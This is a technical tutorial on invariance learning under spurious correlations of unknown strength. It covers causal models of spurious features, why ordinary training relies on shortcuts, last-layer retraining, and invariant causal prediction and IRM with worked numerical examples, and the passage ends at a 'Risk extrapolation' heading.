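# Invariance learning when the strength of spurious correlations is unknown

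## Spurious features, environments and correlation strength

Invariance learning tries to build machine learning models that rely only on features whose relation to the label stays the same wherever the data come from. In drug discovery, for example, suppose that a small functional group, a cluster of a few atoms such as –OH, decides whether a molecule is active against some protein, and that the rest of the molecule, a large core called the scaffold, has no effect on activity. If most of the active molecules in the training set share one scaffold, perhaps because a laboratory kept modifying the same starting compound, a model can score well by recognising the scaffold. It will then go wrong on active molecules with a different core. Real scaffolds often do affect binding, so the clean split is an idealisation, but the literature on graphs mostly adopts it. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2024),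 in *Empowering Graph Invariance Learning with Deep Spurious Infomax*, stress that the part that determines the label is usually small and the misleading part usually large.

The functional group is an invariant feature, C, because its relation to the label is the same in every set of molecules. The scaffold is a spurious feature, S, because it correlates with the label in training but that relation can change at test time. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the same distinction with photographs of cows and camels, where the animal's shape is C and the landscape is S. Most of the cows stand on green pasture and most of the camels on sand, so a network trained on the photographs fails to recognize a cow at the beach.

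An environment (E) is a source or condition of data collection with its own joint distribution of features and labels. In the cow example, one country might supply photographs in which 80% of the cows stand on pasture, and another country photographs in which 90% do. This difference is evidence that the link between pasture and cows varies from place to place, and shuffling the two sets together removes that evidence. For molecules, examples of environments include the scaffold family and the assay, meaning the laboratory procedure that measured the activity (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022, *Learning Causally Invariant Representations for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs*).

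### The risk that methods try to minimise

Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools the training data and picks the model with the lowest average loss. This is sensible if the test examples come from the same mixture. Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation means good performance when they do not. To make that a definite target, let Rₑ(f) be the risk of model f in environment e, that is, its expected loss on an example from e. Arjovsky and colleagues aim at the worst-environment risk:

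R_OOD(f) = max Rₑ(f), taken over every environment e in a set E_all.

E_all contains the training environments and also many that nobody has sampled. The best model is the one for which this maximum is smallest.

The aim is impossible to achieve without some limit on E_all. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero et al., 2021) gives the argument for two-class problems. Whatever classifier a method returns, E_all could include an environment where every label is the opposite of the classifier's prediction, which would make the worst-case error 100%. So every method has to assume something about how environments differ. Methods usually assume that P(Y|C), the distribution of the label Y given C, stays fixed while the relation between S and the label may change.

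### How a graph becomes a vector

Graph classification is the main setting for what follows. A molecule enters the model as a graph in which atoms are nodes, bonds are edges, and each node carries a vector of numbers describing its atom. A graph neural network (GNN) updates these vectors in rounds. In each round a node collects its neighbours' vectors, combines them by a sum or a mean into a single message, and computes a new vector for itself from that message and its old vector. After three rounds a node's vector reflects everything within three bonds. A last step, the readout, pools all the node vectors into one graph vector, again with an operation such as a sum or mean for which the order of the nodes is irrelevant, and a classifier predicts the label from the result. In symbols, for a node v:

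- message: m(v) = AGGREGATE of h(u) over all neighbours u of v
- update: new h(v) = UPDATE(h(v), m(v))
- readout: h(G) = READOUT of h(v) over all nodes v in the graph G

A plain mean gives every atom the same weight, so if the functional group has 5 atoms and the scaffold has 20, the scaffold supplies four fifths of the average. Many graph methods therefore try to find the invariant subgraph, which C generates, before classifying the graph. They set aside the rest, the spurious subgraph, which S generates.

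### Entropy and mutual information

Correlation strength, how reliably a feature goes along with the label, has two common measures. The agreement rate is the share of examples in which feature and label match. The alternative comes from information theory. The entropy of a variable X,

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

measures in bits how uncertain its value is, and a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Mutual information is the reduction: I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

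Suppose half the molecules in a dataset are active and each molecule has one of two scaffolds, with 90% of the active molecules having one scaffold and 90% of the inactive molecules having the other. Let S be the scaffold and Y the activity. The two scaffolds are equally common overall, so H(S) = 1 bit. Given the activity, H(S|Y) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, so I(S;Y) = H(S) − H(S|Y) is about 0.53 bits. A low H(S|Y) therefore means a strong correlation, though it is easy to mistake it for a weak one.

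Entropy also doesn't depend on the direction of the correlation. A scaffold that matches the activity only 10% of the time has the same H(S|Y), 0.47 bits, as one that matches 90% of the time, because a consistent mismatch is as informative as a consistent match. But a model that learned to rely on the scaffold from the 90% data would predict well in the 90% case and badly in the 10% case.

### FIIF and PIIF

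S can become correlated with the label in two ways, and much of the theory depends on which one applies. Ahuja and colleagues distinguish fully informative invariant features (FIIF) from partially informative ones (PIIF), and Chen and colleagues express this distinction for graphs as two causal diagrams. In the equations, which omit noise terms, ":=" means "is generated from" and G is the observed graph.

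| | Diagram | Label | Spurious feature | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIIF | Y ← C → S ← E | Y := f(C) | S := g(C, E) | G := h(C, S) |
| PIIF | C → Y → S ← E | Y := f(C) | S := g(Y, E) | G := h(C, S) |

Once C is known, S gives no further information about the label under FIIF, but it does under PIIF, because there S is generated from the label. The two cases differ only when the omitted noise terms make the step from C to Y partly random. If C determined Y exactly, S could add nothing under PIIF either.

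Most datasets with human labels are FIIF, according to Ahuja and colleagues. An annotator looks at a handwritten digit and writes down its value, and the colour of the ink has no influence. Their everyday case of PIIF is a blurred photograph, where the annotator cannot make out the object and goes by the background. (Strictly, the arrow then runs from background to label, so the case fits PIIF as a statement about information better than it fits the diagram.)

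Coloured versions of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, exist in both forms. In the FIIF version, the digit fully determines the label. In the PIIF version, the experimenters first flip a quarter of the labels at random and then choose the colour based on the resulting label, so the colour carries some information about which labels they flipped that the digit's shape does not.

The two models also differ in how much information S can carry about the label. Under FIIF, S gets all its information about the label through C, so I(S;Y) can never exceed I(C;Y). This follows from the data processing inequality, the rule that processing a signal cannot add information. Halder, Dissanayake and Dutta (2025), in *Learning Invariant Graph Representations Through Redundant Information*, prove the related result that S has no unique information about the label under FIIF. They also show that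 under PIIF, S may carry more information about the label than C, the same amount or less. In their example, the label is C plus noise and S is the label plus noise. When the first noise term is much larger than the second, S predicts the label better than C does.

Real data can contain both kinds at once. Chen and colleagues allow for this with a mixed model in which one part of S follows C and another follows Y.

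### The two-piece model

The running example from here on is the simplest PIIF case. It comes from Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, who call its products two-piece graphs:

1. Draw the label Y, +1 or −1 with equal probability.
2. Set C equal to Y, except that with probability α it takes the opposite sign. Set S in the same way with probability β. Given the label, the two flips are independent.
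3. Let C pick one small graph from a fixed pair and S another from a second pair, and join the two pieces at random.

Only β changes between environments. The recipe draws the label first and then C, which reverses an arrow in the PIIF diagram. This is harmless because, with balanced labels and symmetric flips, the joint distribution is the same as if C were a fair coin flip and the label a noisy copy of it.

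Let α = 0.2 and β = 0.1. C then matches the label 80% of the time and S matches it 90% of the time. S also gives information about the label that C does not, as PIIF requires. Given only C = +1, the probability that Y = +1 is 0.8. If S is +1 as well, the probability rises to 0.72/0.74, about 0.97. If S is −1, it falls to 0.08/0.26, about 0.31.

A rule that predicts the value of C is wrong 20% of the time in every environment. A rule that predicts the value of S is wrong with probability β, which depends on the environment. If E_all includes an environment with β = 0.5, S is pure noise there and no rule can get below 20% error, so the worst-environment risk of any rule is at least 0.2. The rule that predicts C achieves this bound, so it has the lowest possible worst-environment risk.

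Published tables need some care, because they often list agreement rates where the definition has flip probabilities. The pair {0.8, 0.9} in the results of Chen and colleagues means that C has strength 0.8 and S has strength 0.9. In the two-class model this corresponds to α = 0.2 and β = 0.1. Yao and colleagues go further and write "α = 0.8, β = 0.9" for this setting, with the same letters that they define elsewhere as flip probabilities. Translated into the two-class model, the four settings in common use are:

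| Listed pair | α | β | H(C\|Y), bits | H(S\|Y), bits | Better predictor in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {0.8, 0.6} | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.97 | C |
| {0.8, 0.7} | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.88 | C |
| {0.8, 0.9} | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.47 | S |
| {0.7, 0.9} | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.47 | S |

The experiments use three classes. In the three-class definition of Chen and colleagues, a piece that fails to copy the label takes one of the three types at random, so it still matches the label a third of the time. A copying rate of 0.8 therefore gives an agreement rate of 0.8 + 0.2/3, or about 0.87. However, they describe their test sets, which have a spurious strength of 0.33, as unbiased, and this makes sense only if 0.33 is an agreement rate. The ranking of C and S is the same on either reading, but a reported value of 0.8 need not mean that the best possible classifier errs 20% of the time.

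### SPMotif

*Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Wang et al., 2022) introduced Spurious-Motif (SPMotif), the other synthetic benchmark that recurs in this literature. The benchmark has 18,000 graphs in three classes. Each graph joins a small motif (cycle, house or crane) to a base (tree, ladder or wheel), and the motif alone sets the label. In training, each motif appears with one particular base at rate b and with each of the other two at rate (1 − b)/2. With b = 0.9, for instance, 90% of the house graphs might have a tree as base, 5% a ladder and 5% a wheel. At b = 1/3, motif and base are independent.

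SPMotif is an FIIF dataset. Because the motif C determines the label, H(C|Y) is zero at every b. H(S|Y) falls from 1.58 bits at b = 1/3 to 0.57 bits at b = 0.9, so the base S becomes a strong predictor of the label, but never a better one than the motif. Only a two-piece dataset can show how a method behaves when S predicts the label better than C does.

The test set also differs between versions. Wu and colleagues pair motifs and bases at random in the test set but include larger bases, so graph size changes as well as the correlation. The size change probably explains part of the low scores, since ERM reached only 43% accuracy even after training on balanced pairs. *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection* (2026) describes b as 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 in training and 1/3 in testing, and mentions no change in size.

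### What the person training the model does not know

Training data like these include graphs and their labels but don't mark which nodes belong to C. They usually lack environment labels too, because sorting graphs by source takes expert knowledge.

The value of β at test time is also unknown. A scaffold that matched the activity in 90% of the training molecules may match it in half of the test molecules, or in a tenth. Yao and colleagues let the joint distribution of S and Y vary arbitrarily.

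The person also doesn't know whether C or S is the better predictor in the training data. Although the functional group determines the activity, measurement error can make the scaffold the better predictor. If a fifth of the recorded activities are wrong, even the right functional group agrees with the record only 80% of the time, and a scaffold tied to the recorded activity itself can do better. In 2022 Chen and colleagues built their method on the assumption that H(C|Y) ≤ H(S|Y), meaning that C is at least as strongly tied to the label as S. A year later, in the paper that introduced two-piece graphs, several of the same researchers wrote that in practice it is usually unknown which correlation is stronger. A method based on the wrong order can keep the scaffold and discard the functional group, and without environment labels the person cannot always detect the mistake from the pooled data.

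## Why ordinary training fails when the correlation changes

The two-piece model is simple enough that one can work out the best training predictor by hand. A feature that matches the label with probability q moves the log-odds of the label by ln(q/(1 − q)). With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, C contributes ln 4, about 1.39, and S contributes ln 9, about 2.20. The flips are independent given the label, so the contributions add:

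log-odds of Y = +1, given C and S: 1.39 C + 2.20 S

If C and S disagree, the sum takes the sign of S, so the most accurate classifier for the training data always predicts S. ERM searches for this classifier, which is 90% accurate in training but 10% accurate if β becomes 0.9.

With β = 0.3 in training, S contributes only ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. The best classifier now follows C whenever the two features disagree, and it scores 80% in every environment, although nothing about C has changed. The classifier switches features at β = α, where both predict the label equally well. The table holds α at 0.2 and varies β across that threshold. Its weights come from fitting Y with aC + bS by least squares, which gives a = u(1 − v²)/(1 − u²v²) and b = v(1 − u²)/(1 − u²v²), where u = 1 − 2α and v = 1 − 2β.

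| β in training | Log-odds from S | Weight on C (a) | Weight on S (b) | Training accuracy | Accuracy at β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.20 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 90% | 10% |
| 0.19 | 1.45 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 81% | 10% |
| 0.21 | 1.32 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 80% | 80% |

When β in training rises from 0.19 to 0.21, the weights hardly change, but accuracy after the reversal jumps from 10% to 80%. A least-squares or probabilistic model uses both features on either side of this threshold, so training above it protects the predicted labels but not the model's confidence in them. With β = 0.3 in training, the model predicts the value of C with 90% confidence if S agrees and 63% if S disagrees. After β rises to 0.9, accuracy is still 80%, but these confidences are nearly backwards because C is right only 31% of the time when S agrees and 97% when S disagrees.

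Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), failed when the colour correlation changed in a version of Coloured MNIST with a quarter of the labels flipped. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) pooled two training environments where the colour matched the label 90% and 80% of the time, and tested on one where it matched 10% of the time. The ERM network scored 91.1% in training and 23.7% at test, while a network trained on grey images scored 73.0% at test. If the two training environments are equal in size, no rule based on digit and colour can exceed 85% accuracy in training, so the ERM network must also have fitted some individual examples.

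### Simplicity bias

When α = 0, C determines the label and the least-squares weight on S is zero, so by this arithmetic ordinary training should not fail when the correlation changes. SPMotif has this property, as does any set of photographs in which the animal is plainly visible. Yet networks trained on such data often rely on S. The literature offers several explanations, which can all be true at once.

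Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a feature's complexity by counting the straight pieces in the boundary needed to separate the classes. A linear coordinate, with one class on the left and the other on the right, needs one piece. A 5-slab coordinate, in which the classes alternate in five bands, needs four. In their synthetic data, they combined one linear coordinate with 49 slab coordinates, each of which predicted the label perfectly on its own.

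Shuffling a coordinate's values among the examples tests whether a trained network relies on it to rank positive examples above negative ones. Shuffling the linear coordinate reduced the ranking to chance, while shuffling all 49 slab coordinates had no effect. The networks were able to learn the slabs, since they reached 100% accuracy when the linear coordinate was missing. Image networks of the time similarly used the digit and ignored the vehicle when trained on pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 placed above a car or truck.

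Shah and colleagues also prove a version of this for a network with one hidden layer, trained on data with a linear coordinate and a 3-slab coordinate. Intuitively, the first gradient steps depend mostly on each coordinate's linear correlation with the label, which is zero for the slab coordinate because one class lies on both sides of the other. The weight on the linear coordinate grows immediately, and the loss is already small by the time the slab coordinate could matter.

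Their most troubling experiment made the linear coordinate noisy, so that it could predict only 95% of the labels, and left the slabs perfect. The networks still used only the linear coordinate and scored about 95% on new data. Here S is the weaker predictor and the network follows it anyway, so the threshold at β = α is no protection. (Training accuracy was above 98%, which again points to fitted exceptions.)

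It is less clear how general this bias is. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, observed that the demonstrations of extreme bias used semi-synthetic datasets, where features are easy to define, and set out to define the bias rigorously for small networks. The training algorithm may matter too. Shah and colleagues saw the bias with several optimisers, but *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) reports a difference between optimisers on Boolean data with a simple spurious feature and a complex invariant one. Networks trained with plain stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights from small random batches, relied heavily on the simple feature. Networks trained with Adam, a variant that adapts the step size for each weight, learned more of the complex one.

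### Gradient starvation

A network learns S first because S is simpler, and learning stops there because the gradients shrink. Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, scales each example's gradient by the probability the model still gives to the wrong label, which is 0.5 at the start of two-class training. Suppose a network learns the scaffold first and soon classifies every molecule with the usual scaffold correctly at 99% confidence. The scaling factor for each of those molecules is now 0.01, a fiftieth of its original value. Those molecules also contain the functional group, so the gradient for learning the functional group from them has been scaled down by the same amount.

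Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named this gradient starvation and showed that frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki and colleagues later gave it a definition. Let z₂ be the trained network's response to feature 2 and s₁ the strength of feature 1. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

dz₂/d(s₁²) < 0,

so that strengthening one feature lowers the final response to the other. They prove that this happens with two coupled features of unequal strength, for a network so wide that its output is close to a linear function of its parameters.

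If confident predictions cause the starvation, penalising large outputs should reduce it. Pezeshki and colleagues replaced the usual penalty on the weights with one on the squared outputs, and accuracy on the reversed Coloured MNIST rose from 23.7% to 68.4%. The network still learned the colour, and scored 9.4% on blank coloured images, the same as the ERM network. But it also learned the digits and was less confident in its predictions from colour. This is good evidence that confident predictions cause the starvation, but weaker evidence that the penalty works as a remedy, because they tuned it on the test environment.

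### Geometric and statistical skew

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, asked whether ERM still fails when S has no such advantage. In their tasks, C determines the label, and a linear boundary on C is enough to predict it. S takes two values and sometimes doesn't match the label. They found two reasons why even a linear model relies on S.

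The geometric reason for this failure involves the max-margin classifier, the boundary that stays as far as possible from the nearest training points. Equivalently, it is the classifier with the smallest weight vector that gives every point a margin of at least 1.

1. Fitting more points takes larger weights. Nagarajan and colleagues measured this on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. They don't explain it, but suspect that larger samples contain harder examples.
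2. Classifying the whole training set by C alone therefore takes a large weight vector, w_all.
3. The alternative is to let S handle the majority, where it matches the label, and use C only for the minority. This takes a smaller vector, w_min, plus some weight on S.
4. If the minority is small, the combination is cheaper, and the max-margin classifier uses it.

With r = ‖w_min‖/‖w_all‖ and S = ±1, they prove that the weight on S satisfies

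1 − 2√r ≤ w_S ≤ 1/r − 1.

A stronger correlation leaves fewer minority points, which lowers r and forces the weight on S up. The weight is at most 0.25 at r = 0.8 and at least 0.8 at r = 0.01, but at r = 0.25 the bounds only place it between 0 and 3. Reversing S lowers a point's margin by twice this weight, so a point with margin 1 is misclassified once the weight exceeds 0.5.

The statistical reason applies even to a dataset with only four distinct points, (C, S) = (±1, ±1), where the max-margin classifier ignores S. Let C always match the label and S match it in a share p of the examples, and train by gradient descent on the exponential loss. The first step raises the weight on C in proportion to 1 and the weight on S in proportion to p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. At p = 0.9, S gets 80% as much weight as C. Later steps correct this slowly because the gradients shrink along with the loss. Solving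 the equations for this case shows that the weight on S settles at ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), about 1.10 at p = 0.9, while the weight on C grows like ln t, where t is training time. The ratio of S's weight to C's therefore falls only as 1/ln t, so halving it requires squaring the training time. Nagarajan and colleagues prove the same rate for their whole class of tasks, with a factor that grows with p and is zero at p = 0.5.

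In the four-point case, the weight on C always stays larger than the weight on S, so reversing S shrinks the margin without changing any prediction. The reversal causes errors when S also has a larger scale, or when both skews act together.

Experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 isolated the statistical effect in real networks by duplicating the majority examples in a balanced dataset until they outnumbered the minority ten to one. Copies don't move the max-margin boundary, but networks trained on the duplicated data were still more vulnerable to changes in S on both datasets.

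### How correlation strength sets the pace

The factor 2p − 1 turns up again in Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*. They prove, again for very wide networks, that a network learns S faster than C early in training if

(strength of S) × (2p − 1) > strength of C.

At p = 0.9, S has to be 1.25 times as strong as C for this, and at p = 0.6 it has to be five times as strong. The same study also tracked a network on Waterbirds, a benchmark of composite photographs that mostly show waterbirds against water and landbirds against land. The network's response to the background alone rose much faster than its response to the bird alone.

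A network that learns the spurious feature S first can still learn the invariant feature C later. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) trained networks on Boolean features whose complexity they could set, and measured how long the networks took to learn C. The strength of the spurious correlation made little difference up to a threshold, beyond which the time rose steeply. But even when S agreed with the label 99% of the time, the network eventually learned C perfectly. It also learned some of C while it was still learning S, which is a problem for debiasing methods that rely on an early phase in which the network learns only the shortcut.

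LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, have since proved part of this picture without the very-wide-network approximation. In their model, the label is the exclusive-or of two input bits, and a third bit matches the label in all but a share λ of examples, the minority. The weights on the third bit grow exponentially from the start. The weights on the other two bits grow at a similar rate but from a much smaller push, and their growth nearly stops once the third bit has made the network's predictions on the majority confident. If λ shrinks faster than 1/log d as the number of input bits d grows, accuracy tends to 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority, even after roughly as much training as is enough to learn the exclusive-or without the shortcut.

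For a fixed λ they have simulations, in which C can overtake S if λ is large enough, and a calculation for a single idealised neuron. C there grows at the rate

R(λ) = 2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ).

Time here means training steps multiplied by the learning rate. If the weight on C starts at 0.01, C overtakes S at time 13 for λ = 0.1, at 59 for λ = 0.01 and at about 400 for λ = 0.001. The formula is reliable only for strong correlations. Because the idealisation ties the neuron's output weight to its weight on S, R also falls to zero as λ approaches ½, even though there is no shortcut to overcome there.

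### Memorising the exceptions

Qiu et al. and LaBonte and Muthukumar drew fresh examples at every training step, so new exceptions to the spurious rule kept pushing the network towards C. The exceptions in a real training set are fixed, so a network can memorize them.

Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of memorization in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*. Each of their examples had an invariant feature and a spurious feature, which matched the label 90% of the time and was scaled up to make it faster to learn. In one version, each example also had many coordinates of its own random noise. Without the noise, the model first learned the spurious feature and classified the majority correctly. The remaining loss came mostly from the exceptions, and to reduce it the model had to shift to the invariant feature, after which it classified new examples well. With the noise, the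 model also started with the spurious feature, but it then used the noise to identify each exception individually. Training loss fell to zero without the model shifting to the invariant feature.

Both outcomes have been proved for linear models. With enough noise dimensions and a spurious feature that is learned fast enough, the classifier fits every training example and predicts S on every new one. This is the worst case for anyone who checks only training accuracy, because the memorised exceptions hide the failure.

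On Waterbirds, Bayat and colleagues estimated how much the model's confidence in each training image depended on having trained on that image. The dependence was higher for birds on the unusual background, as the account predicts. This is not conclusive, because models tend to memorise rare examples of any kind. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) adds some support. At a high learning rate on Coloured MNIST, single large updates repeatedly undid a neuron's growing use of colour, and these updates probably came from mispredicted exceptions. If so, an exception can still undo the network's reliance on the shortcut as long as the network hasn't memorised that exception.

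### Retraining the last layer

A network that fails after a reversal has often still learned C. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks on Waterbirds with different correlation strengths and measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background the network handles worst. It fell from 91.9% with balanced training backgrounds to 73.8% when 95% of them matched the bird, and to 38.4% when all of them did. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey at test time, all three networks scored about 94%.

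The networks could evidently recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight. So Kirichenko and colleagues kept everything except the last layer, which turns the learned features into a prediction, and fitted a new last layer on a small held-out set in which all groups were equally common. In the two-piece model, this amounts to refitting at β = 0.5, where the least-squares weight on S is zero.

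| Dataset | Spurious feature | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, retrained | Mean, ERM | Mean, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments (toxicity) | groups mentioned | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

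Mean accuracy falls because the background and the other shortcuts really do help on data that resemble the training set.

These networks had all been pretrained at large scale, which may have taught them about birds before they saw Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore repeated the test without pretraining, on stacked pictures like those of Shah and colleagues. When the top half matched the label in every training example, worst-group accuracy was 0%. A new last layer still recovered the bottom half well when that half showed a handwritten digit or an item of clothing, but not when it showed a car or truck. At 99% and 95% correlation, it recovered all three kinds of image. So a network can represent a feature without using it in its predictions, and the finding of Shah and colleagues still holds for predictions.

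Qiu and colleagues offer a reason why the repair works. In their networks, separate groups of neurons learned C and S, and the S neurons continued to encode S even after the network had learned C. Retraining mainly lowered the last-layer weights attached to the S neurons. LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations show the same separation when the correlation is moderate. Their theorem implies that the repair fails under an extreme correlation, because the network hardly learns C and retraining the last layer cannot recover it.

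The results have held up on newer benchmarks, with some loss. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) reports that last-layer retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 87.3% on NICO++, a dataset of objects in varied contexts. This was about level with the paper's own method, which retrains the whole network on images with artificially varied backgrounds. On MetaShift, a similar dataset, last-layer retraining raised accuracy from 61.3% to 72.8%, but the paper's method reached 81.7%, so better features were available there than the ones ERM had learned.

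The larger limitation is the need for a balanced set. To build one for the drug example, a chemist would have to know that the scaffold was the problem, then find molecules whose scaffold is unrelated to their activity. Invariance penalties try to avoid the need for a balanced set by comparing environments during training.

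## How invariant risk minimisation and its relatives work

The methods in this family descend from a statistical test for causes. Suppose a biologist wants to know which genes directly affect the activity Y of a target gene, and has measurements both from normal cells and from cells with various other genes knocked out. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start from the fact that the distribution of Y given all its direct causes stays the same when an intervention acts on any variable other than Y. A set that leaves out a cause, or includes an effect of Y, often lacks this property. Their procedure, invariant causal prediction, has three steps:

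1. List every subset of the measured variables, including the empty set.
2. For each subset, test whether the regression of Y on it has the same coefficients and the same spread of errors in every environment. Reject the subset if not.
3. Report only the variables that belong to every subset still standing.

The true set of causes passes step 2 with high probability, say 95%, and whenever it passes, every reported variable is a true cause. So the procedure reports a false cause at most 5% of the time, even if nobody knows what the interventions were.

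The drawback is that the method often identifies no variables. With a single environment, there is nothing to compare, so the test keeps the empty set and the method reports no variables. The same happens in the two-piece model with α = 0.2 and two environments, β = 0.1 and β = 0.3. Given enough data, the test rejects {S} and {C, S}. It keeps {C}, but it also keeps the empty set because half the labels are +1 in both environments. These two sets share no variables, so the method reports none.

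Selecting a subset of the measured variables is more basically limited for photographs and molecules, where the variables are pixels or atoms. A cow, for example, does not occupy the same pixels in every photograph. The number of subsets also doubles with each added variable.

### From subsets to representations

Arjovsky and colleagues kept the requirement of invariance but applied it to a learned representation Φ, a function that turns the input into features. A classifier w then turns the features into a prediction, written w ∘ Φ. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is the problem

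minimise Σ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w, summed over the training environments,

subject to: in every training environment e, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower risk than w.

For squared loss and cross-entropy, the best classifier depends only on the average label given the features. The constraint therefore holds exactly when E[Y | Φ = h] is the same in every training environment where the feature value h occurs. In the two-piece model, a representation that keeps only C satisfies the constraint, and so does one that discards everything. IRM chooses the one with the lower risk, so it finds C, whereas invariant causal prediction returns nothing.

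The condition is also weaker than the one Peters and colleagues test, since it involves only the average of Y and not its whole distribution. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, Y equals a cause X₁ plus noise whose variance is 10 in one environment and 20 in another. The regression of Y on X₁ has slope 1 in both, so X₁ satisfies the IRM constraint, but a test for equal spread of errors would reject it.

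### The gradient penalty

IRM is a two-level optimisation problem because checking whether a candidate Φ satisfies the constraint requires solving a separate training problem in each environment. This is too slow to repeat at every step of training a neural network, so the practical version, IRMv1, avoids these inner problems.

1. Only the combination w ∘ Φ makes predictions. Halving the representation and doubling the classifier changes nothing, and the same goes for any other reversible change that w undoes. So one may fix the classifier at w = 1 and let Φ output the prediction itself.
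2. The constraint becomes that no environment would gain from multiplying the output by some number other than 1. For a convex loss, this holds exactly when the derivative of the risk with respect to w is zero at w = 1.
3. The squared derivative measures how badly an environment violates the condition, and it can serve as a penalty:

Σ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (dRₑ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ]

The number w is a dummy that training never updates. The penalty changes Φ, and λ sets the weight of invariance relative to accuracy. Fixing w prevents the model from shrinking Φ and enlarging w to match, which would drive the penalty towards zero without changing any predictions.

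Arjovsky and colleagues tried penalising the distance between w and the best classifier in each environment, but found that this distance jumps at the invariant solution, whereas the squared derivative does not. If Φ contains even a trace of S, the best classifier can give that trace an enormous weight, so almost-invariant representations incur a large penalty.

When both Φ and w are linear, one derivative per environment is enough to check invariance. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that a linear predictor v has some representation that meets the IRM constraint exactly when v · ∇Rₑ(v) = 0 in every environment, where the left side is the derivative of the risk at w = 1. The check is weaker for nonlinear classifiers, because some other change might improve a prediction that rescaling cannot. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) prove in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*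 that a predictor can therefore pass the check while still relying on the spurious feature.

### The penalty in the two-piece model

Take squared loss, α = 0.2 and the environments β = 0.1 and β = 0.3, and let the prediction be aS for some number a. Since S² and Y² are always 1,

Rₑ(w·aS) = E[(waS − Y)²] = w²a² − 2wa·E[SY] + 1.

S equals Y with probability 1 − β and −Y with probability β, so E[SY] = 1 − 2β. This is 0.8 in the first environment and 0.4 in the second. Differentiating with respect to w and setting w = 1 gives

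- β = 0.1: 2a² − 1.6a, which is zero at a = 0 and a = 0.8
- β = 0.3: 2a² − 0.8a, which is zero at a = 0 and a = 0.4

The two gradients vanish together only at a = 0, where the prediction ignores S. For a prediction aC, E[CY] = 1 − 2α = 0.6 in both environments, so both gradients are 2a² − 1.2a and vanish together at a = 0.6. (With half the squared loss, which Kamath and colleagues use, every gradient is half as large and the zeros stay where they are.)

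In this example, no prediction aC + bS that gives S a nonzero weight satisfies both zero-gradient conditions. Each condition is an ellipse in the (a, b) plane, and the two ellipses meet only at (0, 0) and (0.6, 0).

Pooling the two environments removes this distinction. With equal amounts of data from each, the average β is 0.2, the same as α. The pooled gradient for aS is the average of the two above, 2a² − 1.2a, which is also the gradient for aC. Both features match the label 80% of the time, and their errors are independent given the label, so swapping C and S leaves the pooled distribution unchanged. Without outside knowledge, no amount of pooled data is enough to distinguish them. Ordinary training gives both the same weight, about 0.44.

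| Prediction | Risk, β = 0.1 | Risk, β = 0.3 | Gradient, β = 0.1 | Gradient, β = 0.3 | Risk, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 C | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 0.6 S | 0.40 | 0.88 | −0.24 | +0.24 | 2.32 |
| 0.44 C + 0.44 S (ERM) | 0.34 | 0.60 | −0.08 | +0.08 | 1.38 |

Summed over the two training environments, the ERM predictor has a risk of 0.94 and a squared gradient of about 0.014, while 0.6C has a risk of 1.28 and a squared gradient of zero. IRMv1 therefore ranks 0.6C above the ERM predictor only if λ is larger than about 25.

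### Risk extrapolation

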